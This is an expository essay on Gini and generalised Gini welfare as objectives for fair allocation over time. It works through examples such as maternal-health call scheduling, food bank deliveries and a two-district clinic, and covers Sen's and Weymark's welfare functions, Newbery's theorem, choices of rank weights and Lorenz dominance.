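# Gini and generalised Gini welfare as objectives for fair allocation over time

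## The problem of sharing a scarce resource round by round

Fair allocation over time is the problem of repeatedly dividing a scarce resource among the same recipients. The recipients may be people, districts, delivery sites or machines, and the resource may be a nurse's time, a truckload of food or computing power. Economists use welfare functions, which combine everyone's benefits into one number for a planner to maximise. One of these is generalised Gini welfare, a weighted sum that gives more weight to the benefits of the worse off. It is named after the Gini index, the best-known measure of income inequality, and computer scientists have adopted it as an objective for automated allocation.

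In each round, a planner divides a limited supply among the same recipients. The planner records what each recipient gains from its share as a number, the recipient's utility. These numbers accumulate, so a district that went without last month starts this month behind. The planner cannot take anything back, since a nurse who has spent the afternoon in one village cannot spend it again in another. Accumulation matters because allocations that are fair in each round may still be unfair over the year. Zahedi and Freeman (2026), in *Credit Fairness*, studied people who draw on a shared pool of resources. They found that maximising the smallest utility in every round separately can leave large gaps in what people receive in total, even between people with the same average demand.

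### Phone calls and food deliveries

The Indian non-profit ARMMAN sends automated voice messages about health to pregnant women and new mothers. About nine in ten of them live below the World Bank's poverty line, and roughly 22% drop out within three months. Health workers phone some of the mothers each week to keep them listening, but there are too few workers to call all of the thousands enrolled. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes SAHELI, a system that began drawing up the weekly call list in April 2022 and has served more than 350,000 mothers. In one trial, a group of 3,000 mothers received 300 calls a week for six weeks. Those 1,800 calls could reach at most 1,800 mothers, leaving at least 1,200 without one.

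A mobile food pantry must make a single load last its whole route. The Food Bank of the Southern Tier in New York State serves seventy distribution sites between shipments, according to *Sequential Fair Allocation* (2021), and its staff must decide how much to leave at each site without knowing what later sites will need. *Sequential Fair Allocation and Routing in Nonprofit Operations* (Gao, Iravani and Sinclair, 2026) models such a trip. The driver learns a site's demand only on arrival, makes an irrevocable allocation and drives on with what remains. The model defines a site's utility as its fill rate, the percentage of its demand that the delivery covers. Serving sites first come, first served would waste no food, but it might leave none for the last sites on the route.

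### Policies and Markov decision processes

A policy is a rule that decides who gets the resource in each situation, either directly or by lottery. Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh (2026) consider a simple case in *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation*, where k units arrive each round for n recipients and the benefits follow the same distribution in every round. A policy is then a list of the recipients' probabilities of getting a unit, p1, ..., pn, which add up to k. A recipient who gains μi on average from one unit has expected utility μi × pi, and their average utility per round approaches this value as the lottery is repeated.

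Often, though, today's allocation changes tomorrow's situation, and the usual model for this is a Markov decision process. The planner observes the current state, picks an action and collects a reward. The process then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. SAHELI models each mother as one such process. Her state is whether she engages that week, meaning that she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, and the action is whether a health worker phones her. Her chance of engaging next week depends on both, so the process has four such probabilities. Each week she engages earns a reward of 1 and any other week earns 0, and the objective is to maximise the long-run total over all mothers. A planner who knows the probabilities can calculate a policy in advance, but otherwise must learn one by trial and error, which is the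 subject of reinforcement learning.

Researchers call a collection of such processes sharing one budget a restless bandit, "restless" because the mothers' habits change even when nobody phones them. Computing the exact best policy is infeasible for large groups. The standard shortcut is to give each recipient a priority score, called the Whittle index, and phone those with the highest scores. A recipient's index is the smallest bonus for not serving them this round that would make the planner indifferent between serving them and not.

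### A clinic and two districts

A much smaller example shows the conflict. A mobile clinic can make one visit a week, to district A or to district B. A visit to A yields 4 units of benefit and a visit to B yields 1, perhaps because A's patients live closer together and the staff can see more of them in a day. The planner's choices don't change these yields. If A gets a share p of the visits, the average weekly utilities are (4p, 1 − p). With p = 1/2, A averages 2 and B averages 0.5. These averages are the same whether the planner tosses a coin every Monday or alternates between the districts.

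The planner can choose only p. If the planner moves one visit in a hundred from A to B, A loses 0.04 and B gains 0.01, so A loses four times whatever B gains.

### Measuring inequality

Suppose three recipients have utilities 1, 4 and 7. The Lorenz curve orders them from worst off to best off and plots their cumulative share of total utility against the fraction of recipients included. The total is 12, so the worst-off third has 1/12 and the worst-off two thirds have 5/12. If all three had equal utility, the curve would be a straight diagonal. The Gini index is the area between the diagonal and the curve, as a fraction of the area under the diagonal. Here the area under the curve is 1/3 and the area under the diagonal is 1/2, so the index is (1/2 − 1/3) / (1/2) = 1/3.

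There is an equivalent formula that compares recipients pair by pair:

G = Σi Σj |ui − uj| / (2n² × mean)

The Gini index G is the average gap between two recipients drawn at random, divided by twice the mean. For (1, 4, 7) the gaps are 3, 6 and 3. The double sum counts each gap twice, giving 24, and the denominator is 2 × 9 × 4 = 72, so G is again 1/3. The index is 0 when all utilities are equal. When one of n recipients has everything, it is 1 − 1/n, which approaches 1 as n grows but is only 1/2 for two recipients.

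One defect of the Gini index as an objective in its own right is that it does not change if everyone's utility doubles or halves. *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange* (Chang, Khare and Shmoys, 2026) notes that a result in which nobody gets anything scores as perfectly equal. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (Chen and Hooker, 2020) argues, more fundamentally, that equality is different from fairness, since minimising inequality gives no particular priority to the badly off. Evening out wealth among millionaires can count for as much as helping the very poor.

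### Ranking whole results

Two results are easy to compare when one is a Pareto improvement on the other, meaning that at least one recipient gains and nobody loses. In the clinic example, this criterion rules out only idle weeks, because any change in p helps one district and hurts the other.

A Pigou–Dalton transfer moves utility from a better-off recipient to a worse-off one, by at most the gap between them. Moving 1 from the best off to the worst off in (1, 4, 7) gives (2, 4, 6), with the same total and a Gini index of 2/9. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Weng, 2019) includes a preference for such transfers among the basic principles of fair optimisation. But the principle covers only transfers that lose nothing, which the clinic cannot make because three quarters of whatever A gives up is lost.

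The planner needs a welfare function to rank the remaining cases. The utilitarian objective is to maximise the sum of utilities, or equivalently their mean, while the maximin objective is to maximise the utility of the worst-off recipient. Nash welfare is the product of the utilities, so doubling one recipient's utility doubles welfare whether that utility was high or low.

*Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Killian, Jain and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example in which the three disagree. Two groups share two units. With b units, group 1 has utility 2b + 1 and group 2 has utility 4(b + 1).

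| Units to groups 1 and 2 | Utilities | Sum | Smallest | Product | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | (1, 12) | 13 | 1 | 12 | 0.42 |
| 1 and 1 | (3, 8) | 11 | 3 | 24 | 0.23 |
| 2 and 0 | (5, 4) | 9 | 4 | 20 | 0.06 |

A utilitarian planner picks the first row, a Nash planner the second and a maximin planner the third. Each rule has awkward cases. Weng points out that maximin ranks an outcome where everyone has 1 above one where a single recipient has 0 and all the others have 100. Chang and colleagues observe that a single recipient at zero makes the Nash product zero, however well the others do.

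### Why maximising the total worries people

In the clinic example, the total is 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p. It rises as more visits go to A, so the utilitarian planner sets p = 1. District A then averages 4 and B never gets anything. The Gini index is 1/2, the highest possible value for two recipients. A planner using maximin or Nash welfare would send some visits to B.

B would get nothing even if a visit there were worth nearly as much as a visit to A. If a visit to A yielded 1.01, the total would be 1 + 0.01p, which is still largest at p = 1. Waiting does not help B either, because a year without visits adds nothing to the value of the next one. The sum also does not depend on how the benefits are distributed, so (1, 4, 7) and (4, 4, 4) count as equally good. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020) use generalised Gini welfare in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*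 because a system that maximises the total may sacrifice some of its users.

Chen and Hooker give the example of a power cut after a natural disaster. Crews that go to the cities first reconnect the most households per day, but rural customers face very long blackouts. In kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. Chang and colleagues describe four patient-donor pairs where either the first and second can swap, or the second, third and fourth can. A planner who maximises transplants always chooses the three-way exchange, so the first patient has no chance of a transplant. A lottery between the two exchanges would give that patient a chance but produce fewer transplants on average.

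Complete exclusion is not limited to the hand-picked numbers of the two-district example. *Planning to Fairly Allocate* (Herlihy, Prins and colleagues, 2021) simulated 1,000 random pairs of recipients, with one unit to give each day for a year and a Whittle-index rule to choose who got it. Both recipients would always have benefited from being served, but in 515 of the 1,000 runs the rule never served one of them. In most of the other runs, it served both about equally often. *Efficient Resource Allocation with Fairness Constraints in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Li and Varakantham, 2022) simulated 100 recipients, with 10 places a round for 1,000 rounds. Equal turns would have given each recipient 100 services, but almost half got none, while 30% got more than 50. Both populations are artificial, so these percentages should not be read as forecasts for any real clinic.

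Li and Varakantham also explain how neglect can lead to more neglect. A patient whom nobody contacts may deteriorate to a state in which one contact achieves little. The expected gain from serving that patient then falls, and so does the patient's priority. Whole communities can end up neglected this way.

In 2021 data from ARMMAN's programme, which had 71 calls per round for 2,127 mothers, *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* (2024) reports that a large percentage of the calls went to low-risk mothers, who already had other resources and stood to gain little. This was partly because of the utility being summed. The reward was 1 for a mother who listened and 0 for one who did not, regardless of how much listening helped her health, so a fairer way of adding up the same rewards would not by itself have corrected the problem.

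The utilitarian can also fairly reply that the benefits lost by spreading the resource around are benefits to people too. When the clinic goes to B for one week, A's patients lose four units. The ARMMAN field trial in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) gives an idea of how large such losses can be. The trial covered 23,003 mothers in three groups over seven weeks. In one group, an algorithm chose about 225 mothers a week for a call. In the second, the same number of calls went out in simple rotation, and the third group got no calls. Verma and colleagues report that, compared with no calls, the algorithm's choices cut the cumulative loss of engagement by 32%. Rotation cut it by 5.2%, which the trial could not distinguish from no effect. The direct comparison between the two schedules is less secure (p = 0.098), but on these figures rotation took the same working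 hours as the algorithm's schedule and achieved very little.

Equal turns do not guarantee equal results either. Killian and colleagues imagine a diabetes programme with a few glucose monitors to send out each month. One group of patients responds quickly to a monitor, a second needs one for about twice as long, and a third improves without any. Maximising total benefit favours the first group and neglects the second, while strict rotation wastes monitors on the third. Chen and Hooker start from the view that those in greatest need should have some priority, "but not at unlimited cost".

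## From the Gini index to a welfare function

Minimising the Gini index directly can make everyone worse off, because the index depends only on how a total is divided. The index is 0 for utilities (1, 1) and 0.1 for (2, 3), so a planner minimising it would choose (1, 1), although both recipients would be better off with (2, 3). Philosophers use the term "levelling down" for reducing inequality by making some people worse off and nobody better off.

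### Sen's repair

In the 1970s the economist Amartya Sen proposed multiplying the mean by one minus the index:

Gini welfare = mean × (1 − G)

The mean multiplied by one minus the Gini index is 1 for (1, 1) and 2.5 × 0.9 = 2.25 for (2, 3), so the planner now chooses (2, 3). Eytan Sheshinski built a welfare function on the same product in 1972, as Stark (2022) recalls in *Relation Between a Social Welfare Function and the Gini Index of Income Inequality*.

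The utilities (1, 4, 7) have mean 4 and Gini index 1/3, so their Gini welfare is 8/3. Three recipients with 8/3 each would have the same welfare from a total of 8 instead of 12. A planner with this objective would therefore give up as much as a third of the total to make everyone equal. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a World Bank handbook, interprets the index as the percentage of welfare lost to inequality.

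### The same number as a weighted sum

Gini welfare also equals the expected lower utility of two recipients drawn at random with replacement, and this is the form that generalises. The lower of two numbers is their average minus half the gap between them, so the expected lower utility is the mean minus half the average gap. Since G is the average gap divided by twice the mean, half the average gap equals mean × G. The expected lower utility is therefore mean − mean × G, which is Gini welfare.

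It remains to count how often each recipient supplies the lower value. There are n² ordered draws. The recipient ranked i from the bottom supplies it once when drawn twice, and twice for each of the n − i recipients ranked above, because either of the pair may come up first. That makes 2(n − i) + 1 draws. Writing u(i) for the i-th smallest utility,

mean × (1 − G) = Σi [(2(n − i) + 1) / n²] × u(i)

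With three recipients, the weights are 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9. For (1, 4, 7), the weighted sum is (5 + 12 + 7)/9 = 24/9 = 8/3, as before. The weights always add up to one because the first n odd numbers sum to n².

With two recipients the weights are 3/4 and 1/4, which are too close together to help district B in the mobile clinic example. As long as A is ahead, the clinic's Gini welfare is 3/4 × (1 − p) + 1/4 × 4p = (3 + p)/4. This is highest at p = 1, so the planner still sends every visit to A. A unit for B counts three times as much as a unit for A, but A loses four units for each one that B gains.

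The answer also depends on which formula for the index the planner uses. Ray (2023), in *Notes on "Notes on the Gini Coefficient"*, points out that two are common, one dividing by n² and the other by n(n − 1). With a fixed number of recipients, both rank distributions by inequality in the same order, but they produce different objectives when used in mean × (1 − G). The second formula corresponds to drawing two different recipients, so the best-off recipient never supplies the lower value and has weight 0. For two recipients, welfare is then the smaller utility, and the clinic's best p falls from 1 to 1/5.

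### Weymark's generalisation

Weymark (1981), in *Generalized Gini Inequality Indices*, kept the sorting and freed the weights. Generalised Gini welfare is

W(u) = w1 u(1) + w2 u(2) + ... + wn u(n), with w1 ≥ w2 ≥ ... ≥ wn ≥ 0

where the weights sum to one. Equal weights give the utilitarian objective, and putting all the weight on w1 gives maximin. The odd-number weights above give Gini welfare. Computer scientists often place the formula in a broader family, the ordered weighted average, which Ronald Yager introduced in 1988. An ordered weighted average also sorts the values before weighting them, but its weights may follow any pattern. Putting all the weight on the middle value, for example, gives the median. Generalised Gini welfare is the case in which the weights never rise from the worst off to the best off.

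If two distributions have the same total and the Lorenz curve of one lies above the other's, every set of strictly decreasing weights ranks them in the same way, because a series of transfers from richer to poorer people can turn the distribution with the lower curve into the one with the higher curve. When the curves cross, the ranking depends on the weights. Sen's *Poverty, Inequality and Unemployment* (1973) gives an example from two surveys of rural consumption in India in 1964–65. In the first survey, the poorest tenth had a larger share of consumption than in the second (3.77% against 3.48%), but the Gini index was also higher (0.32 against 0.29), so consumption looks more unequal by that measure.

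### What each feature of the formula does

Weng requires a fair welfare function to increase with Pareto improvements, treat equals equally and increase with Pigou–Dalton transfers. Siddique and colleagues trace each requirement to one feature of the formula.

If all the weights are positive, welfare rises whenever one recipient gains and nobody loses, because no entry in the sorted list falls and at least one rises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* calls this requirement Strong Pareto. A weight of zero violates it. Maximin gives zero weight to everyone but the worst-off recipient, so it scores (1, 5) and (1, 9) equally.

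Sorting the utilities makes the welfare function anonymous. For example, (1, 4, 7) and (7, 1, 4) have the same welfare because it doesn't matter which recipient has which utility. This prevents a planner from favouring a district for its identity alone. It also prevents the planner from honouring a district's prior claim, unless the utilities already reflect that claim. Siddique and colleagues assume that all recipients have equal claims.

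With strictly decreasing weights, every Pigou–Dalton transfer raises welfare. If a small amount e moves from the recipient at rank j to one at a lower rank i, welfare rises by e × (wi − wj). The ranks may change during a transfer, but the giver stays above the receiver until half the gap between them has been transferred. Transferring more than half swaps their places. For example, moving 4 units from the best off to the worst off in (1, 4, 7) gives (5, 4, 3), which has the same welfare as (3, 4, 5), the result of moving 2. Both transfers raise Gini welfare from 24/9 to 32/9. If two neighbouring weights are equal, a transfer between those ranks leaves welfare unchanged, and the planner is utilitarian between them.

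### Weymark's axioms

Other formulas also have these three properties, including any sum of the form f(u1) + ... + f(un) in which f rises ever more slowly. An axiom that Weymark called weak independence of income source distinguishes generalised Gini welfare from these formulas. It applies when three lists of utilities put the recipients in the same order, from worst off to best off. Adding the third list to each of the other two must not change which of those two is better.

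Suppose that one plan gives districts A, B and C utilities of (1, 4, 7) and another gives them (2, 2, 9). Gini welfare is 24/9 for the first and 25/9 for the second, so the second is better. Now suppose that a separate programme adds (0, 1, 5) under either plan. The totals are (1, 5, 12) and (2, 3, 14), with welfare of 32/9 and 33/9, so the second plan is still better by the same margin. But if the programme instead adds (6, 0, 0), the totals are (7, 4, 7) and (8, 2, 9), and B is now the worst off under both plans. Welfare is 48/9 for the first plan and 43/9 for the second, so the first is better. The axiom allows this reversal because the added utilities put the districts in a different order from the plans.

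The restriction to a common order is essential. Among lists with the same order, the axiom and continuity (small changes in utility never make the ranking jump) require a weighted sum with fixed weights. Anonymity means the same weights apply to every other order, the transfer principle prevents them from rising with rank, and the Pareto requirement rules out negative ones. If independence had to hold for every added list, a single set of weights, attached to named recipients, would have to apply to all orders. Anonymity would make those weights equal, leaving only the utilitarian sum.

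Sen had earlier derived the ordinary Gini ranking from four axioms for dividing a fixed total. One gives the larger weight to the worse of two positions, another has each person judge a position by its income alone, and a third keeps the highest and lowest weights the same for every distribution. The last, which Sen thought perhaps the most controversial, makes the difference between two people's weights depend only on how many positions lie between them. This produces the equal steps in the weights 5, 3, 1. Weymark's family keeps the dependence on rank but does not require equal steps. Elchanan Ben Porath and Itzhak Gilboa characterised the generalised family for a fixed total in 1994, and Weymark (1995) gave a different proof in *An Alternative Proof of Ben Porath and Gilboa's Generalized Gini Characterization Theorem*.

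### Ranks instead of amounts

Chen and Hooker's complaint about evening out wealth among millionaires also applies to the welfare function. Moving one unit from the best off to the worst off raises Gini welfare by 5/9 − 1/9 = 4/9 in both (1, 4, 7) and (101, 104, 107). In *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing a Class of Convex Fairness Measures*, Tsang and Shehadeh (2022) adopt this feature as an axiom for a related class of inequality measures, requiring that the effect of a small change in someone's utility depend on that person's rank and not on the utility level.

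A planner who thinks that an hour of nursing matters more to someone in agony than to someone in mild discomfort can build that into the utilities. For example, if utility is the square root of hours received, the first hours count for more than later ones before any rank weights apply. The rank weights then express only part of the judgement about need, and somebody still has to decide how fast the value of an extra hour falls.

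Sen identified a related limitation. The value of a transfer depends on how many people rank between the giver and the receiver. With utilities (1, 4, 7), moving a unit from the person with 7 to the person with 1 raises welfare by 4/9. If the middle person's utility rises from 4 to 8, the same transfer raises welfare by only 2/9, although the giver and receiver start with the same utilities as before.

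### When a third recipient changes the answer

This dependence on other people can reverse a decision. Suppose the planner must choose between utilities of (4, 4) and (2, 9) for districts A and B, and neither option affects district C.

| C's utility | Gini welfare if A and B have (4, 4) | Gini welfare if A and B have (2, 9) | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16/9 | 15/9 | (4, 4) |
| 10 | 42/9 | 47/9 | (2, 9) |

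If A and B move from (4, 4) to (2, 9), A loses 2 units and B gains 5. When C is the worst off, A and B have weights in the ratio 3 to 1, and the loss outweighs the gain. When C is the best off, the ratio is 5 to 3, and the gain outweighs the loss. A critic will say that C's situation is irrelevant to a choice that does not affect C. This dependence is also a practical problem, since regional offices cannot settle their own allocations without knowing how everyone elsewhere is doing.

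Defenders answer that fairness is comparative, so it matters whether anyone is worse off than A. That explains why other people's positions should count, but not why A's priority over B should be 3 to 1 when C is poorer than both and 5 to 3 when C is richer than both. Weights that fall by a constant factor from each rank to the next avoid this reversal, but a third recipient who stands between A and B would still change A's priority over B.

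The philosopher Lara Buchak defends weighting by rank differently, by asking what rational people would choose if they did not know which position they would occupy. She argues that they should be averse to risk and so give extra weight to the worse positions. Nebel's *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020) objects that, when outcomes are uncertain, this reasoning recommends some choices that every rational individual concerned would reject, and others that are certain to produce a worse distribution. The objection applies to Buchak's argument for the weights and to its extension of them to uncertain outcomes, but does not settle whether a planner may use them when outcomes are certain.

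### Newbery's theorem

Anthony Atkinson's approach, published in 1970, avoids any dependence on third parties by applying the same function f to each person's income and adding up the results. This function rises with income, but ever more slowly, so an extra unit counts for more when it goes to a poorer person. Atkinson objected that the Gini index does not have this form. In *A Theorem on the Measurement of Inequality*, Newbery (1970) proved that no sum of this kind ranks all distributions of a fixed total in the same order as the Gini index.

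Three lists of utilities show why no sum of Atkinson's kind can rank allocations as the Gini index does. The lists (0, 6, 6), (1, 4, 7) and (2, 2, 8) all add up to 12 and have a Gini index of 1/3, so a planner who follows the index must be indifferent between them. The middle list is halfway between the other two. Because f rises more and more slowly, its value at a halfway point is greater than the average of its values at the two ends. Any sum of Atkinson's kind therefore gives (1, 4, 7) a higher score than the average of the other two scores, so the three lists cannot tie. Different rank weights would break this tie but create others like it.

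The theorem is correct, but that leaves open whether a planner should care about it. Sen replied that adding up separate individual values is itself a strong and possibly objectionable restriction. He conceded, though, that dropping it does not by itself solve the problem, since any welfare function that always strictly prefers the halfway list runs into the same three-way tie. Rewarding transfers from rich to poor does not require such a preference. A planner can count all such transfers as improvements and still be indifferent to a move from (1, 4, 7) to (2, 2, 8), in which the worst off and the best off each gain 1 and the middle recipient loses 2.

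Changing what counts as an individual's utility also avoids Newbery's negative result. *Social Welfare and the Gini Coefficient Revisited* (1985) extends that result, then reverses it by letting each person's utility depend on their position in the distribution or on their deprivation relative to others. If each recipient's utility is reduced by the total amount by which others are ahead, divided by n, the average of the adjusted utilities is Gini welfare. For (1, 4, 7), the adjusted utilities are 1 − 9/3 = −2, 4 − 3/3 = 3 and 7, which average 8/3.

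That interpretation suits incomes better than clinic visits. People may mind earning less than their neighbours, but a patient's infection doesn't clear up more slowly because another district has more visits. For allocation problems, it is more natural to treat the weights as the planner's priorities and accept that no sum like Atkinson's will reproduce them.

### Gains at the top

Stark (2025), in *On a Transformation of the Gini Coefficient into a Well-Behaved Social Welfare Function*, raises the opposite of the levelling-down objection. With two people, Sen's welfare is (3y1 + y2)/4, where y2 is the higher income, so any rise in y2 increases welfare even though it widens the gap. Stark finds this worrying because the index was included to penalise inequality. In 1997, Sen defended the adjusted mean as "an intuitive and usable welfare indicator".

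Stark's alternative gives a weight α to the stress of having less than others and a weight 1 − α to total income:

(1 − α)(y1 + y2) − α(y2 − y1)/2

If α is above 2/3, a rise in the higher income reduces welfare. With α = 0.8, (1, 1) scores 0.4 and (1, 2) scores 0.2. Given (1, 2), a planner with this objective would take a unit from the second person and throw it away, which is levelling down again. If one person's gain distresses another, the planner can record that as lower utility for the distressed person. Where there is no such distress, as with most health visits or food deliveries, there is no good reason to count a better-off person's gain as a loss.

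### Waiting times and other negative utilities

Some planners share out burdens. In Weng's test case, a traffic light controls eight lanes, and the aim is to share waiting time fairly among them. The natural utility is minus the wait, so waits of 1, 4 and 7 minutes become utilities of −1, −4 and −7. The Gini formula then gives 24/(2 × 9 × −4) = −1/3, but an amount of inequality cannot be negative. For utilities of −3, 0 and 4, the formula gives about 4.7, far above the index's usual maximum of 1. For utilities of −3, 0 and 3, the mean is zero, so the index is undefined.

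The weighted sum does not have this problem. The welfare of the three lanes is (5 × −7 + 3 × −4 + 1 × −1)/9 = −48/9, or about −5.3. The index breaks down because it divides by the mean, whereas Gini welfare is the mean minus half the average gap. Tsang and Shehadeh call the undivided sum of gaps the Gini deviation. Adding the same amount to everyone's utility leaves every gap unchanged and raises welfare by exactly that amount, so a planner can measure time saved from any common baseline without changing the ranking of policies. This is possible because Gini welfare ignores how badly off people are in absolute terms, which was an objection earlier. Nash welfare, by contrast, requires positive utilities and a meaningful zero.

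A planner can also work with the burdens directly, by sorting them from largest to smallest, giving the largest burden the largest weight and minimising the weighted sum. Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues (2017) do this in *Multi-objective Bandits* to balance the wear on the cells of a battery, and call the weighted sum the generalised Gini index. For the waits of 1, 4 and 7 minutes it is 48/9, which equals mean × (1 + G). Minimising mean × (1 − G) on waiting times would reward inequality, since three waits of 4 minutes score 4 while waits of 1, 4 and 7 minutes score about 2.7.

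## Choosing the rank weights

Weymark's axioms rule out weights that rise with rank but don't determine their exact values. For two districts, the planner may choose any weights from (1/2, 1/2) to (1, 0).

The ratio between two weights works as an exchange rate. If the worst-off recipient loses one unit, the second-worst-off must gain w1/w2 units to make up for it, provided that nobody's rank changes. With the Gini weights for three recipients (5/9, 3/9 and 1/9), either the second-worst-off must gain 5/3 of a unit or the best-off must gain 5 units.

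Economists often approach this question by imagining a leaky bucket. The planner uses it to carry utility from a better-off recipient to a worse-off one, and must decide how much can leak on the way before the transfer is no longer worthwhile. Carrying a unit from rank j down to rank i raises welfare only if more than wj/wi of it arrives, so the largest acceptable leak is 1 − wj/wi. Creedy and Subramanian (2022) point out in *Exploring A New Class of Inequality Measures and Associated Value Judgements* that this limit depends only on the two ranks, not on how much either person has. With weights 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9, the largest acceptable leak is 80% from the best off to the worst off, and 40% from the middle recipient to the worst off.

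With two recipients, a transfer from the better-off to the worse-off raises Gini welfare only if no more than 67% of the benefit is lost. Moving a clinic visit from A to B loses 75%, so it lowers Gini welfare.

### The limiting cases

With equal weights, the utilitarian case, a transfer lowers welfare if any of it is lost. Under maximin, a transfer to the worst off raises welfare as long as some of it arrives, but (1, 2, 9) and (1, 4, 5) have the same welfare.

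Siddique and colleagues list two ways to break such ties. The first gives everyone above the worst off the same tiny weight, which favours (1, 2, 9) because its total is larger. The second, leximin, compares the worst off first, then the second worst off if the worst off are tied, and so on up the ranks, so it favours (1, 4, 5).

Generalised Gini welfare approaches leximin as the ratio between each rank's weight and the next grows. The ratio needed to match leximin depends on the sizes of the gains and losses. Leximin prefers (2, 2, 2) to (1, 4, 7), although the worst off gains only 1 while the others lose 2 and 5. Weights in the ratio 16 to 4 to 1 produce the same choice, since the weighted gain of 16 exceeds the weighted loss of 4 × 2 + 1 × 5 = 13. But if the best-off recipient had 700 instead of 7, each weight would have to be more than 27 times the next. No fixed set of weights reproduces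 leximin for every possible pair of allocations.

### Solving the clinic example

With p again standing for A's share of the visits, B is the worse off whenever p is above 1/5, and welfare is then

w1 × (1 − p) + w2 × 4p = w1 + (4w2 − w1) × p

If w1/w2 is below 4, welfare rises with p and the planner sends every visit to A. If w1/w2 is above 4, welfare falls as p rises, so the planner reduces p to 1/5, which gives A one visit in five and both districts an average of 0.8. Reducing p further would make A the worse-off district, and each visit moved would take four units from A to give one to the better-off district. If the ratio is exactly 4, all values of p from 1/5 to 1 are equally good.

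Planners with ratios of 3.9 and 4.1 have nearly the same ethical views, yet the first gets a combined utility of 4 a week and the second only 1.6. The jump occurs because welfare is a straight line in p as long as the order of the districts stays the same, and a straight line is highest at one of its ends. Here the ends are p = 1, where B has nothing, and the point of equality, where the order changes. Alternating between the districts, a compromise that many people would suggest, is therefore not the single best policy under any rank weights.

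Adding recipients creates more possible stopping points of the same kind. Suppose a third district, C, gains 2 units from a visit. A planner with Gini weights would then send a third of the visits to A and two thirds to C, giving each an average of 4/3, and never visit B. Welfare is 0.59 under this plan, against 0.57 if all three districts are equal and 0.44 if A gets every visit. Including B would require a w1 above 4/7, slightly more than the Gini weight of 5/9. Gini welfare can therefore exclude a recipient completely, like the utilitarian sum, when that recipient gains little from each visit.

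The jump also depends on the assumption that the tenth visit to a district does as much good as the first. If benefits instead grow with the square root of a district's share of visits, A averages 4√p and B averages √(1 − p), and the straight lines become curves. A's share then changes gradually with the weights, from 94% under equal weights to 64% under Gini weights. A planner who finds the all-or-nothing answer absurd should check this assumption before changing the weights.

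### Common weighting schemes

Donaldson and Weymark (1980) introduced a family of weights with one adjustable number, here δ, in *A single-parameter generalization of the Gini indices of inequality*. The recipient ranked i from the bottom has the weight

wi = ((n − i + 1)/n)^δ − ((n − i)/n)^δ

Setting δ = 1 makes all the weights equal, δ = 2 gives the Gini weights, and as δ grows the weights approach those of maximin. When δ is a whole number, welfare is the expected utility of the worst off among δ recipients drawn at random with replacement, which extends the two-person draw behind Gini welfare. For two recipients, w1/w2 is 2^δ − 1, so the clinic's policy switches at a δ of about 2.32. The numbering of the family varies between papers. *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare* (2025) uses a parameter one higher than δ, so 2 gives the mean and 3 gives Gini welfare.

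Many machine learning papers instead use weights proportional to 1/2^i, which halve from each rank to the next. Creedy and Subramanian study weights built from running totals of the Fibonacci numbers 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on. Before rescaling, the best-off person has weight 1 and those below have weights 2, 4, 7, 12 and so on. In a large population, each person's weight is about 1.6 times that of the person ranked just above them, for most of the ranking.

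| Scheme | w1/w2 with 2 recipients | Weight on the worst-off tenth of 10 recipients | Weight on the worst-off tenth of 100 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (δ = 1) | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| Gini weights (δ = 2) | 3 | 19% | 19% |
| Donaldson and Weymark, δ = 3 | 7 | 27% | 27% |
| Fibonacci weights | 2 | 39% | 99.2% |
| Halving weights | 2 | 50% | 99.9% |

With two recipients, halving the weight at each rank gives the worse off less priority than the Gini weights do. With 100, it is close to maximin, because the ten worst off receive 99.9% of the weight. The eleventh-worst-off would then have to gain more than 1,024 units to outweigh a one-unit loss to the worst off, compared with about 1.1 units under the Gini weights. Halving can also cause numerical problems. Neural networks often use arithmetic with about seven significant digits, so if utilities are of similar size, gains to anyone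 better off than roughly the 25th-worst-off are lost to rounding.

The Donaldson–Weymark weights avoid this problem because they depend on a recipient's position as a fraction of the population. Replacing every recipient with ten identical ones leaves welfare the same. However, the weights fall fastest, in relative terms, among the people who need help least. With 100 recipients, the Gini weights are proportional to 199, 197, 195, ..., 3, 1. A transfer from the second-worst-off to the worst-off can leak only 1% without lowering welfare, while a transfer from the best-off to the second-best-off can leak 67%.

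A planner may still prefer to reduce the weights by a constant factor, because then a third recipient who is better or worse off than two others cannot reverse a choice between them. The weights can fall more slowly than by half at each rank. For 100 recipients, weights that fall by about 1.7% per rank put 19% of the total weight on the ten worst off. A factor chosen this way suits only that population size, so a food bank that tuned its weights on a pilot with ten sites would have to choose again before extending the scheme to all seventy.

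### When people disagree about the weights

Bossert and Dutta (2018) write in *The Measurement of Welfare Change* that there are "no firm ethical reasons for preferring one generalized Gini function over another". However, some allocations can be ranked without choosing weights. Lorenz curves rank some pairs with equal totals, and generalised Lorenz dominance extends the test to unequal totals. One allocation dominates another if, when each one's utilities are added from lowest to highest, none of its running totals is lower and at least one is higher. It is then at least as good under every admissible weight vector. For example, (2, 5, 6) dominates (1, 4, 7) because its running totals are 2, 7 and 13, compared with 1, 5 and 12.

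The proof takes one line. If Uk is the total utility of the k worst-off recipients, generalised Gini welfare equals

(w1 − w2) × U1 + (w2 − w3) × U2 + ... + wn × Un

Since the weights never rise with rank, none of the multipliers is negative, and higher running totals cannot reduce welfare. Conversely, if an allocation has a lower total for its k worst-off recipients than another, a planner who spreads all the weight equally over those k ranks will prefer the other. Bossert and Dutta recall that Shorrocks and Kakwani proved a broader result in the 1980s. If one allocation dominates another, every welfare function that rises with Pareto improvements and Pigou–Dalton transfers ranks it at least as high, including the sums that Atkinson favoured.

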